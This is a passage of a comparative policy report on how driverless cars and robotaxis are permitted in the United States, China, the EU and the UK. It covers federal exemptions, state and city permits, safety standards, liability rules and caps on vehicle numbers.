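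NHTSA's actions count against Tesla's argument. The agency exempted Zoox from the brake-pedal rule and is now rewriting that rule, and neither step would be necessary if the rule did not apply to driverless cars. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Lyft, told Axios in August that the Zoox decision would help Tesla to self-certify, because NHTSA had conceded that the standards do not measure the quality of the driving software. That is true, but the September investigation concerns the missing hardware. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who told Ars Technica that Tesla's decision to ignore the exemption process was "gobsmacking".

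Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until 30 October. It replied but marked the entire file as confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Delay also helps Tesla, because new standards could make the dispute irrelevant for future cars.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can raise the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year, and it has not done so despite attempts since 2017. That year the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the cap in stages to 100,000 and stopped states from regulating how automated systems perform, but the Senate never passed it. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which a House subcommittee approved in February, would raise the cap to 90,000 and place the same limit on states.

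After the Zoox decision, Baker Donelson judged that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled. The cap still applied in September, when Tesla was arguing that it needed no exemption. A separate House draft of May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would require makers of self-driving commercial vehicles to document that the vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. The draft covers federal rules for trucks and buses and would not settle the future of robotaxis.

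If NHTSA completes a standard for automated driving, existing law will stop states from enforcing a different one on the same aspect of performance. States would keep their powers over registration, traffic law and taxi licensing, so a city closed to driverless cars might stay closed even under a national standard.

### What the states require

The table sets out who has to approve a paid driverless service in six places.

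| Place | Permission to drive with nobody at the wheel | Permission to charge fares | Driverless taxis open to the public in autumn 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Written statement to the state | State ride-hailing permit | Yes |
| Texas | State authorisation, since May 2026 | State rules; cities have no say over self-driving cars | Yes |
| California | Series of DMV permits | Separate series of Public Utilities Commission permits | Yes |
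| New York City | None available | City taxi regulator | No |
| Boston | No state law provides for it | No route without a driver | No |
| Washington DC | None available | No route without a driver | No |

Arizona invited testing by executive order in 2015 and in 2018 set terms for driverless cars that the legislature later turned into law. A company tells the state in writing that its cars meet federal standards or have an exemption, and that they can obey traffic law and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the system fails. It also gives the police instructions for dealing with the cars. Arizona does not inspect the software or make the company pass through stages. Waymo needed only a ride-hailing permit to charge fares, and it received one in January 2018.

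Texas required even less. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars that were insured, registered, able to obey traffic law and fitted with a recording device, and it barred cities from adding rules. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, no state official had to approve the service.

That same month, Texas adopted a stricter law. Since 28 May 2026, a company that runs driverless cars commercially has needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. It must certify that its cars meet the earlier conditions and can stop safely if the system fails, and it must supply a plan for emergency crews. More importantly, the department can now quickly restrict, suspend or cancel an authorisation if the cars endanger the public, though it still relies on the company's word when granting one. The certification covers compliance with federal standards, so a federal ruling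 against the Cybercab could also threaten Tesla's position in Austin.

Two California agencies issue permits for self-driving cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for deployment. The Public Utilities Commission issues pilot permits for carrying passengers, with or without a safety driver, but companies may not charge for those rides. To charge fares, a company needs a deployment permit from each agency.

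Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018, but almost five years passed before it could charge the public for driverless rides, in August 2023. In Arizona it went from regular driverless testing to a paid service open to anyone in three years. The permit process only partly explains the difference. Waymo did not carry even its own employees in San Francisco without a safety driver until 2022, so it was still working on the technology for much of that time.

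California's permit process causes delay, but it also gives the state information. Companies file trip data with the commission and must report collisions to the DMV. No comparable trip data exist for Texas. California can also act on what it learns, as the DMV did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a manufacturer a formal notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

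California's cities have much less power. San Francisco's officials objected strongly to the 2023 expansion of driverless taxis, and the commission approved it anyway.

### Where the law keeps the driver in

New York State requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, and its exception for testing self-driving cars has required a licensed person in the driver's seat. New York City also requires its own testing permit, and its powerful taxi regulator licenses both the cars and their drivers. In August 2025 the city gave Waymo its first permit, for up to eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial services outside New York City, but she dropped the plan the next month for lack of support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and unions had campaigned against it.

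Massachusetts has no law that provides for a car with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo has acknowledged that it needs one before it can open in Boston. In 2025, members of Boston's city council proposed requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving car. A 2012 law in Washington DC requires a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take control. Waymo announced in March 2025 that it would open there in 2026, although the city had not changed that law. In autumn 2026, Washington was still not on Waymo's list of cities.

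### Phoenix and New York as a test

Comparing Phoenix with New York gives a rough test of how much state law matters. Both cities are under the same federal rules, and Waymo has driven the same model of car in each. Phoenix has had a driverless service open to the public since 2020, while New York has none, even though it has one of the largest taxi markets in the country.

Waymo might have chosen Phoenix before New York even if the laws had been the same, because Phoenix has wide roads and little rain, while New York has snow, dense traffic and crowds of pedestrians. But difficult driving conditions cannot explain why New York still has no service, because Waymo already operates in the crowded centre of San Francisco and has opened in Denver, where it snows. New York's law also requires a driver in the car on quiet suburban streets in Buffalo, not just in Manhattan.

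Nebraska and North Dakota have allowed driverless cars for years but have no robotaxis, presumably because companies see richer markets elsewhere. State law can explain why a large, attractive city has no robotaxis, but it is much less useful for predicting which cities in permissive states will get them next.

### The case for and against the American system

Supporters value the system's speed. In a willing state, a company with a conventional car can begin as soon as it trusts its technology, and then learn from conditions that no test track reproduces. Waymo did this in the Phoenix suburbs and brought years of experience to California's stricter regulators. Supporters also like that one state's bad choice does not bind the other 49.

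Morrison describes NHTSA's approach as balanced, with fewer barriers to new designs and firm enforcement afterwards. Support for the Zoox exemption extended well beyond the industry to cyclists, disability rights groups, conservative women's groups and some road safety organisations, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) treats driverless cars as the safer option and blames lawyers who profit from crashes for holding them back.

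The main objection is that nobody outside the company has to test the driving before the public is exposed to it. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that officials were favouring mass deployment without evidence that the cars are safe. Transport workers' unions opposed the Zoox exemption. NHTSA's own warnings give the objection some support. In July 2026 Morrison complained of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, which the regulator identified after the cars were in service. An independent test beforehand might have caught some of these failures, but only if it had covered situations such as building fires and police cordons.

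Critics on both sides dislike the patchwork of state rules, for different reasons. Companies want one national rule so that they can expand without campaigning in every state, and NHTSA argues that the patchwork has stifled innovation. Safety groups worry that Congress will take away the states' powers before any federal standard exists to replace them. Reason, a magazine that favours deregulation, also worries that national rules could end up suiting whichever company comes first, because NHTSA intends its oversight to evolve along with Zoox's technology.

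## How China permits driverless cars

In China, national ministries write the general rules for self-driving cars and cities issue the permits. The ministries decide which vehicles may go into production and what a company must do before it tests on public roads. City governments choose the roads and decide when a company may operate without a safety driver. A Chinese operator therefore deals with each city separately, much as an American operator deals with each state, but the ministries can delay deployment in every city at once.

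### National rules and city permits

China's basic rules for road tests took effect in September 2021. Three ministries issued them: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which approves vehicles for production; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the traffic police; and the Ministry of Transport. The fullest guide in English is *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Its compiler produced it with several language models, checked it with experts in China and warns that it is not authoritative.

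In December 2023 the transport ministry added guidance for taxis. A fully automated taxi may run with a remote safety officer instead of one on board if the city government agrees and there is at least one officer for every three cars.

Inside a city, several departments share the work. Under Xiamen's draft rules (2026), the industry bureau coordinates and checks each vehicle against MIIT's list of approved models. The traffic police issue temporary number plates, and the transport bureau oversees commercial services. The rules distinguish three activities:

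- **Road testing** tries out the automated system.
- **Demonstration application** carries people or goods as a trial.
- **Demonstration operation** does the same as a business.

Wuxi's rules divide each of these into a version with a driver and a version without, and companies have to work their way up.

Le Quotidien du Peuple en ligne's *Plus de 20 000 licences d'essai pour véhicules intelligents et connectés* (2026) reports more than 20,000 test licences and 57,000 kilometres of open roads in China. The article gives these as figures for 2026 alone, but they are probably running totals.

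### How Pony.ai worked its way up in Beijing

The city of Beijing issued China's first policy on self-driving cars in 2017, according to the explanatory note to a Beijing testing standard. Pony.ai had test plates there in 2018. Under the city's 2020 testing rules, the transport commission, the traffic police and the economy bureau ran a joint working group. An expert panel assessed each application, and the group authorised an outside body to monitor the tests.

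In November 2021 Beijing let Pony.ai and Baidu charge for rides in the southeastern suburb of Yizhuang, with a safety driver at the wheel. According to CarNewsChina's *Beijing opened 1,000 km of driverless test roads* (2022), the city then moved the safety employee away from the controls in three stages. The employee first sat in the front passenger seat, then sat in the back, and finally worked from outside the car. Pony.ai began carrying passengers with an empty driver's seat in April 2022. Beijing opened its paid pilot for cars with no staff on board in July 2023, according to a headline in APAS's *Auto News August 2023* (2023), and Pony.ai was among the first companies admitted.

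Pony.ai thus took about five years to go from getting test plates to charging fares for driverless rides. Its operating area also grew, and by 2025 its newest cars were running in a zone of 225 square kilometres, according to *Pony.ai begins public road testing of 7th-gen autonomous vehicles in Beijing* (2025).

Companies in China can charge for rides in self-driving cars while the service is still legally a trial. In October 2026 the carmaker Xpeng received a permit for demonstration operations in Guangzhou. Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026) reports that the permit covers the whole city. Xpeng is allowed to charge passengers, but China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes the permit as the last major test before approval for commercial operations.

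Some local rules, including those of Beijing and Shenzhen, provide for recognising test results from elsewhere. But Longport, an investment platform, reports that no large-scale system of recognition exists yet, so a company entering a new city has to start again with safety drivers.

### Mileage and staffing conditions

Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, publishes unusually precise conditions. Since May 2026 a company there has had to cover these distances before it can run a paid service with an empty driver's seat:

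| Next step | What the company must do first |
|---|---|
| Test with an empty driver's seat | 15,000 km of road tests in Pingshan; up to five matching cars may pool their distance |
| Carry passengers or goods that way | 8,000 km of tests with the seat empty |
| Charge for it | 1,000 km or 240 hours of unpaid demonstration by each car with the seat empty |

To run any paid pilot, the company also needs 30,000 km of demonstration driving somewhere in China, or 10,000 km in Pingshan.

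These distances are short. At 200 km per car per day, five cars would finish the first step in 15 days, a single car would finish the second in 40 days, and the third would take five days. An established operator could cover the whole distance in about two months, so most of the time it takes to open a service must go into engineering and official reviews. Driving 24,000 km without a serious crash is also weak evidence of safety, because human drivers rarely have one over that distance.

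Jiangmen, a smaller city in the same province, requires much more. Before a company can charge for driverless rides there, it needs at least 20 test plates or registrations in China, 200,000 km of road tests, 100,000 km of demonstrations and 10,000 passengers carried. A start-up would need years to meet those conditions in Jiangmen alone, so the rule favours companies that are already large.

The staffing rules are more demanding than the mileage rules. Shanghai's new measures, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer for each car that is testing or demonstrating without staff on board. The city can relax this to one officer for three cars at most. Waymo had about 70 people on duty for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, and would have needed 1,000 at Shanghai's most generous ratio. The jobs differ, though, because a Chinese safety officer has to supervise the cars and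 be ready to act.

### The demonstration zones

Chinese cities usually begin by opening a demonstration zone, a defined area with its own permits and often its own roadside equipment. Beijing launched the best-known one in September 2020 in Yizhuang, an industrial development zone. *City drives forward development of autonomous vehicle technology* (Hao, 2025) describes its growth from two roads to 60 square kilometres and then to 600 across three districts. In October 2024 the city announced plans for about 3,000 square kilometres (Xinhua, *Beijing plans to vastly expand autonomous driving test area*, 2024).

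The name "Beijing zone" is used for several areas. The city has fitted 600 square kilometres with equipment. Its plan for a policy pilot zone, where companies can try new kinds of permit, covers Yizhuang new town (225 square kilometres), Daxing airport and about 143 kilometres of motorways and expressways. Officials still approve individual roads within such areas. Beijing's rules for test roads require each district to grade its roads and assess the risks, including the likely effect on public satisfaction, before the traffic police and road owners sign off.

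More than 1,500 vehicles have driven over 70 million kilometres in the Yizhuang zone, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). These include delivery vehicles, sweepers, patrol vehicles and minibuses as well as robotaxis. Waymo's robotaxis drive further in three months than all of the zone's vehicles have in six years.

### How the city rules differ

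| City | Main local law in force since | Area | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | April 2025 | 600 km² equipped, about 3,000 planned | Districts choose the roads |
| Wuhan | March 2025 | About 3,000 km² before the stoppage of March 2026 | Roads graded by safety risk |
| Shenzhen | August 2022 | Opened in tiers | City can list vehicle models itself |
| Guangzhou | February 2025 | Whole city, in Xpeng's case | One permit can cover the whole city |
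| Shanghai | February 2023, for the Pudong district | Approved roads, areas and hours | Staff must reach a stranded car within 15 minutes |

Shenzhen has the most legal freedom. It is a special economic zone, so its legislature may adapt some national laws. In 2022 it passed China's first local law on self-driving cars. The city can register Level 3 and Level 4 cars listed in its own catalogue of approved models instead of the national one, but only for use in Shenzhen. It revised its testing rules in June 2026, and Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) describes a tiered system of roads and strong support for fully driverless tests.

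Shanghai's written rules are stricter. If a crash sets off an airbag or injures someone, the company must stop the activity at once, report within 24 hours and deliver an analysis within five days. Significant software changes need approval before they reach the cars. Full commercial operation, unlike a demonstration, requires the vehicle to be on MIIT's national list, so the city cannot authorise it alone. Shanghai also adopted a new taxi law on 20 November 2026. The October draft supported self-driving taxis in general terms but did not amount to a licence to run them.

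In Wuhan, Apollo Go could operate across about 3,000 square kilometres, the largest driverless area in China. The service closed after its cars stalled in March 2026 and reopened in three districts in August, 凤凰网 reported.

### Why cities compete for operators

Robotaxis bring a city little revenue, but officials want the industry around them, including research, sensors, software and car factories. Under a 2024 draft of Beijing's self-driving law, the city government would have to include the industry in its annual economic plan. The plan for the policy pilot zone calls for a "policy-friendly" business environment. Baidu, Pony.ai and the state-owned carmaker BAIC all have operations in Yizhuang.

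Local carmakers benefit directly from permits. One of Pony.ai's newest robotaxis is an electric car it developed with a BAIC subsidiary. Xpeng, which received Guangzhou's citywide permit, is based in the city. Volkswagen received a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei, where it has a joint venture and a technology centre. A permit in such a city also supports local jobs, which gives officials a reason to grant it.

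Cities can also offer companies land, subsidies or data-centre projects. The terms are seldom public, so it is hard to tell how much these deals have influenced where robotaxis operate.

The close relationship creates a conflict of interest. Subsidiaries of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are helping to draft Beijing's standard for closed-track tests. They know the technology well, but they also have an interest in a test that their own cars will pass. Universities and a police research institute are taking part too, which limits the companies' influence.

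### Traffic law and liability

China's Road Traffic Safety Law has no provisions for a car without a driver. Robotaxis run under ministerial rules, local laws and city permits instead. A draft revision that the national legislature first considered on 25 August 2026 would close this gap with nine articles on automated driving.

Under the draft, a self-driving model would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before its maker could produce or import it. Once registered, the car could drive itself anywhere that met the conditions it was designed for. If it broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would face the penalty unless the company could prove that the automated system was not to blame. Police could obtain the car's data after a crash, and the authorities could suspend or ban a system that posed a road safety risk.

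Some local laws differ from the national draft on who is responsible for the system's mistakes. Jiaxing's rules, which took effect in May 2026, penalize the car's owner or manager, which for a robotaxi would normally be the operator. The national draft would make the vehicle's maker responsible, and companies that put their own software into another firm's car would presumably have to agree by contract on who pays.

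In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide victims' compensation claims under the existing traffic law and Civil Code. If a defect in the car caused the crash, the victim can claim from the manufacturer or seller. If a defect and a careless driver together caused a crash in a car with driver assistance, the victim can also claim from the driver. Courts can order companies to hand over complete records of what the car was doing. Without these records, victims would have little chance of proving a fault in the software.

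### Level 3 cars and the limits on advertising

A private car with Level 3 automation needs approval from national ministries as well as from the city. Four ministries began a pilot programme in November 2023, and their guide to it covers the manufacturer, the organisation that will use the cars, the roads and the grounds for suspension. The guide restricts the cars to designated parts of a city.

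MIIT approved the first two models on 15 December 2025. Changan's Deepal SL03 is approved for up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S for up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Designated fleet companies operate the cars on specified roads, so the approvals did not open general sales. A second batch is in preparation, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

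Volkswagen's Hefei permit is a licence to test, which is a different and much more common kind of permit. It covers Level 3 cars, which are not driverless, although China Economic Review's headline calls it a "driverless car" permit. BYD's December licence is the same kind.

China has also tightened its rules for ordinary driver assistance. In March 2025 three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The next month MIIT told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for Level 2 systems, and not to test unfinished features on customers. A year later the ministry completed a draft mandatory standard for Level 2. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the driver responsible and proposes a start date of 1 January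 2027.

These rules affect far more people than the robotaxi permits do. By July 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 driver assistance, according to an MIIT official quoted by Global Times.

### The mandatory safety standard

China's mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. MIIT completed the final draft in June 2026, the standards authorities issued the standard on 30 July, and MIIT announced it on 4 August. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automated parking, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

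The central requirement is that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The standard approaches this in three ways:

1. The manufacturer must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, from design to operation on the road, and keep a file of evidence that the system is safe.
2. The system must meet requirements for switching on, driving and handing back control. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the person is able to take over.
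3. Inspectors review the company's evidence and confirm it with simulations, track tests and road tests.

Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits to users in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026).

According to 凤凰网, the June draft requires a car to cope using its own equipment when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This directly affects robotaxis, because a company may not leave the problem to its remote staff. A separate standard, already in force, requires each car to carry a recorder similar to an aircraft's black box.

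Companies may not make, sell or import vehicles that fail a mandatory standard. The February draft gave already approved models 13 months to comply, according to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

The United States has no equivalent yet, but Chinese inspectors still have to use a lot of judgment when they compare a system with an "attentive driver". The tests can catch a plainly bad system, but rare failures in a large fleet may not show up until the cars are in service.

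### Does China simply move faster?

The dates only partly support this common claim. Phoenix had a driverless taxi service open to anyone almost two years before Wuhan and Chongqing did. Beijing opened its paid pilot without staff in the cars in July 2023, and California let Waymo charge the public for driverless rides a month later. In an interview for S&P Global's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis*, Pony.ai named China and the United States as the only markets with rules mature enough for driverless services at scale.

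China writes national technical rules much faster than the United States. Its mandatory standard for automated driving systems was published as a draft in February 2026 and was final by July. The public consultation in June lasted just over a week, according to the dates in SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA took 11 months over the Zoox exemption alone. Central planning also gives cities a common direction. In September 2026 nine national agencies set a goal of large-scale use of automated driving by 2030, including on motorways and some city streets.

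Legislation moves more slowly. China's police ministry published its proposal to revise the traffic law in 2021, and five years later the legislature had only reached a first reading. Progress has also been slow in the United States, where Congress has been trying to pass a self-driving law since 2017.

Central control can also stop progress across the country. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that after the failure in Wuhan, the authorities issued no new robotaxi permits anywhere in China for almost three months, although only Baidu's cars had stalled. The first permits after the pause were for tests only, and each city had to complete its own safety review before issuing them. By contrast, when California suspended Cruise in 2023, Waymo kept its permits there and other states left their rules unchanged.

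Companies kept preparing to grow during the pause. Pony.ai's fleet went from just over 1,400 cars in late March to 2,768 at the end of September, though some of the new cars may have been waiting for permits. By October Guangzhou was again approving paid services, including Xpeng's. China's advantage is therefore greatest when the ministries and a city both want a service to expand. An operator in Arizona needs far fewer approvals.

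### What is not public

Chinese officials receive a lot of data about these cars. In Shanghai, companies must send data continuously to a public platform and suspend operations if the connection fails. They must also file quarterly reports during demonstrations. But no Chinese city is known to publish anything comparable to California's records of trips and collisions, so outsiders cannot calculate a Chinese fleet's crash rate from official data.

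Cities publish their general rules for permits, often in full, but the conditions attached to a particular company's permit usually become known only if the company announces them, and companies have little reason to advertise restrictions. These conditions include the number of cars, the hours, the exact roads and the number of remote staff.

In April 2026 Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation into the stoppage. By early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Baidu's cars had by then been carrying passengers in the city again for a month.

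## How Europe permits driverless cars

In Europe, a public authority has to approve a car model before the maker can sell it. For a driverless car, the authority examines the automated driving system as well as the brakes and lights. The EU has had approval rules for driverless cars since 2022, but they cover only the vehicle. Each country still decides whether a car may use its roads with nobody at the wheel, and whether it may carry paying passengers. An operator that wants to open in ten EU countries must therefore meet one set of vehicle rules and up to ten sets of traffic and taxi rules.

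### The same car in Phoenix and Munich

Under type approval, the maker submits documents and sample vehicles to an approval authority in an EU country, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). Independent testers, called technical services, do much of the checking. If the model passes, the authority issues a certificate, and the maker can sell matching cars across the EU without repeating the tests in each country.

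If a company converts an electric SUV into a robotaxi, as Waymo did with the Jaguar, no federal official has to look at the added computer before the car carries passengers in Phoenix. In Munich, the carmaker's existing approval does not cover the new system, so the company has to seek approval for it.

| Step | Phoenix | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Original SUV | Carmaker certifies it | Authority has approved the model |
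| Automated driving system | No federal approval | Authority reviews the safety evidence and tests the system |
| Number of cars | No federal limit | 1,500 registrations per type per year across the EU |
| Driving with nobody at the wheel | Written statement to Arizona | German authorities approve the operating area |
| Charging fares | State ride-hailing permit | Licence under German passenger transport law |

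Regulators in Europe and the United States can both order a recall, but only Europe requires the company to persuade an authority beforehand that the system is safe.

Companies can test cars in Europe before they have full approval, but they usually need an exemption from national rules in each country. Apostolos Tzitzikostas, the EU's transport commissioner, described this arrangement in *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union* (Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026), a written answer to a member of the European Parliament. Cars in a European city's pilot may therefore not have passed the EU's tests.

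### What the maker must prove

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the main EU rules. They cover vehicles such as robotaxis that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as cars that park themselves.

The maker must describe the system's operating area and conditions, its sensors and software, and what it does when something fails. It must explain how it chose its test scenarios, report the results and state how uncertain they are. It must also write an operating manual for the transport company, the remote staff and the authorities. The approval authority audits how the company manages safety and runs spot checks and tests to see whether the car matches the documents. After approval, the maker must keep reporting on how the system performs and remains responsible for its safety.

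Some of the requirements concern the driving itself:

- The car must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in.
- It must recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions, and stop safely if it does.
- If a collision is unavoidable, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics, or put the people inside the car ahead of those outside it.
- Remote staff may approve a manoeuvre or suggest a new route, but they may not drive.
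- The car must record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, failures and requests for remote help.

The regulation also sets tests in which a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the car must cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact.

For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the regulation sets a threshold based on the time left before a collision if neither vehicle changes speed. The robotaxi must avoid the collision whenever that time is longer than:

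*v* / (2 × *β*) + *ρ* + *τ* / 2

Here *v* is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, *β* is the robotaxi's maximum braking (6 m/s² if its passengers wear seat belts), *ρ* is its reaction time (0.1 seconds) and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). If the robotaxi is 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) faster than the other car, the threshold is 13.9/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, which is a gap of about 20 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the robotaxi may be unable to avoid a crash and only has to make it less severe. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

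These tests check basic competence. Overall, the system must not increase risk compared with human-driven vehicles doing similar work in similar conditions, which is a broader standard and harder to verify. The suggested target, given in a footnote, is one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may propose a different measure.

No company could confirm that target by test driving before launch. At an average of 30 km/h, 10 million hours is 300 million kilometres, which Waymo's entire fleet would take about 11 months to drive at its current rate. Pony.ai's cars in Zagreb had covered less than a thousandth of that distance by the end of October. European authorities have to rely heavily on simulations and on the maker's own reasoning, so type approval is less of an independent judgment than it sounds.

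### The cap on vehicle numbers

EU law allows these approvals only for small series, with no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type registered in the EU each year. This cap applies even to a converted SUV with all its controls in place, whereas the American cap applies only to vehicles with an exemption.

The Commission has promised to remove the cap in stages. It planned to lift it for self-parking cars in 2025 and for the other uses by 2026, according to a written exchange in May 2025 between a member of the European Parliament and a Commission vice-president (Maran and Séjourné, 2025). The change for self-parking cars came late. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) set the technical requirements in March 2026, and a companion measure, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (European Commission, 2026), followed in June. Neither lifted the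 cap for robotaxis, and it appears to have still been in force in early December.

The cap has not constrained any company so far. Europe has perhaps 100 robotaxis in passenger service, spread over several models, and Tzitzikostas points out that the limit is far above current numbers. But it could still deter companies from investing. Under the cap, a single-model fleet the size of Waymo's would take three years to register, and the 35,000 Lucid SUVs that Uber plans to deploy would take more than 23.

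### Why EU approval is not enough

The 2022 regulation leaves the rules on traffic and local transport services to the member states. According to Tzitzikostas, few have traffic rules that allow highly automated vehicles on their roads. *Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a report on how the regulation works in practice, also concludes that member states need to amend their laws.

**Germany** acted early. Its 2021 law allows driverless cars in regular service if the KBA approves the vehicle, the authorities responsible for the roads approve a defined operating area, and the car is registered. A taxi service also needs a passenger transport licence.

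German law requires a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously, so one person can look after several vehicles. The role is therefore closer to Waymo's remote assistance than to Shanghai's remote safety officers. In 2025 Germany added an ordinance on remote driving. According to electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026), the ordinance lets a person in a control centre take over in complex situations, which goes further than the help the EU regulation allows remote staff to give.

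Five years after the law passed, Germany still has no driverless taxi service open to the public. Moia has tested its vans in Hamburg with safety drivers. Uber started a pilot in Munich in November 2026, according to a headline on Autohaus' *Autonomes Fahren in Europa*, and Waymo is due to offer driverless rides there from 2027. Two German states, Lower Saxony and Saarland, want the federal government to speed up the move from testing to regular service, as the Social Democratic MEP Bernd Lange reports in *Rückenwind aus Niedersachsen*.

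**France** changed its traffic law in 2021 to make the manufacturer criminally responsible for offences that an approved system commits while driving. Since September 2022 it has also allowed automated transport services on routes or in zones that the operator defines in advance. The operator must show that the whole service is safe, including the route and the remote staff, and an independent assessor reviews the evidence. These rules suit public transport better than a taxi company that wants to keep enlarging its zone. The best-known French service is a WeRide minibus that began running without staff on board in 2025, in a business park in the Drôme.

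**Croatia** has gone furthest with robotaxis, by allowing the Zagreb service to carry invited passengers without a safety driver. It leads because its government was willing to approve one particular service, not because of the size of its market or its influence over European rules.

**Norway** is outside the EU but applies EU vehicle rules through the European Economic Area. It has had a law on self-driving trials since 2018. A company must apply for permission for each project and show that it can run the trial safely. The law made trials such as Moia's in Oslo easy to begin, but eight years later Norway has no driverless taxi service open to the public.

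**Switzerland** introduced permanent rules in March 2025. Driverless vehicles may use routes that the cantons approve, as long as someone monitors the vehicles from a control centre. WeRide announced in November 2025 that it had permission to run its robotaxis near Zurich without safety drivers, but a year later it claimed driverless operation only for its airport bus.

Governments are trying to bring these systems closer together. In June 2026, 18 EU countries signed a declaration on large cross-border test areas, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). They agreed to develop common principles for approval and to coordinate their permits. The signatories include Germany, France and Croatia, but not Spain, where WeRide and Uber plan to open in Madrid. The Commission has set aside €20 million for digital infrastructure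 to support the declaration. However, the declaration is not binding, and a company still needs a separate permit in each country.

### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain is no longer bound by EU vehicle rules and has written the most complete self-driving law in Europe. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act for England, Wales and Scotland in May 2024. The Act covers approval of the driving system, responsibility for its mistakes and permission to carry passengers. Most of it is not yet in force, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

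The Act adds a step after type approval. Once a vehicle meets the ordinary technical rules, it also needs government authorisation as self-driving. To get it, the vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. This excludes every Level 2 car, however capable. The Act also makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

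Ministers must set out the detailed safety standard in a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, that standard must require authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. Matching careful and competent drivers is harder than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also hard to measure, since crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest.

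The Act divides responsibility among several parties:

| Who | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or software company | How the vehicle drives, for as long as the authorisation lasts |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with no responsible person on board | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems such as breakdowns |
| Person in the driving seat of a car that may ask for help | Taking over on request; insurance, and other duties unrelated to driving |
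| Insurer | Compensating victims first, then recovering the money from whoever was at fault |

A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way an authorised car drives itself. If that car runs a red light, the government can fine the company behind the system, require changes or withdraw the authorisation. Companies and their senior managers can face criminal charges for hiding or falsifying safety information. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove how the software failed before being paid.

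#### Early permits and the London service

In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward one part of the Act, the permits for automated passenger services. This would allow small commercial pilots without safety drivers to carry passengers from spring 2026 instead of 2027. A permit replaces the ordinary taxi, private hire and bus rules for the service it covers. It can last up to five years and set conditions on where and how the vehicles run.

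The British government cannot issue a permit for a taxi-like service without the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Ministers must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities, and consider whether the service will help the industry learn to serve disabled and older passengers. London therefore has a veto that San Francisco lacked when California approved the expansion of driverless taxis in 2023.

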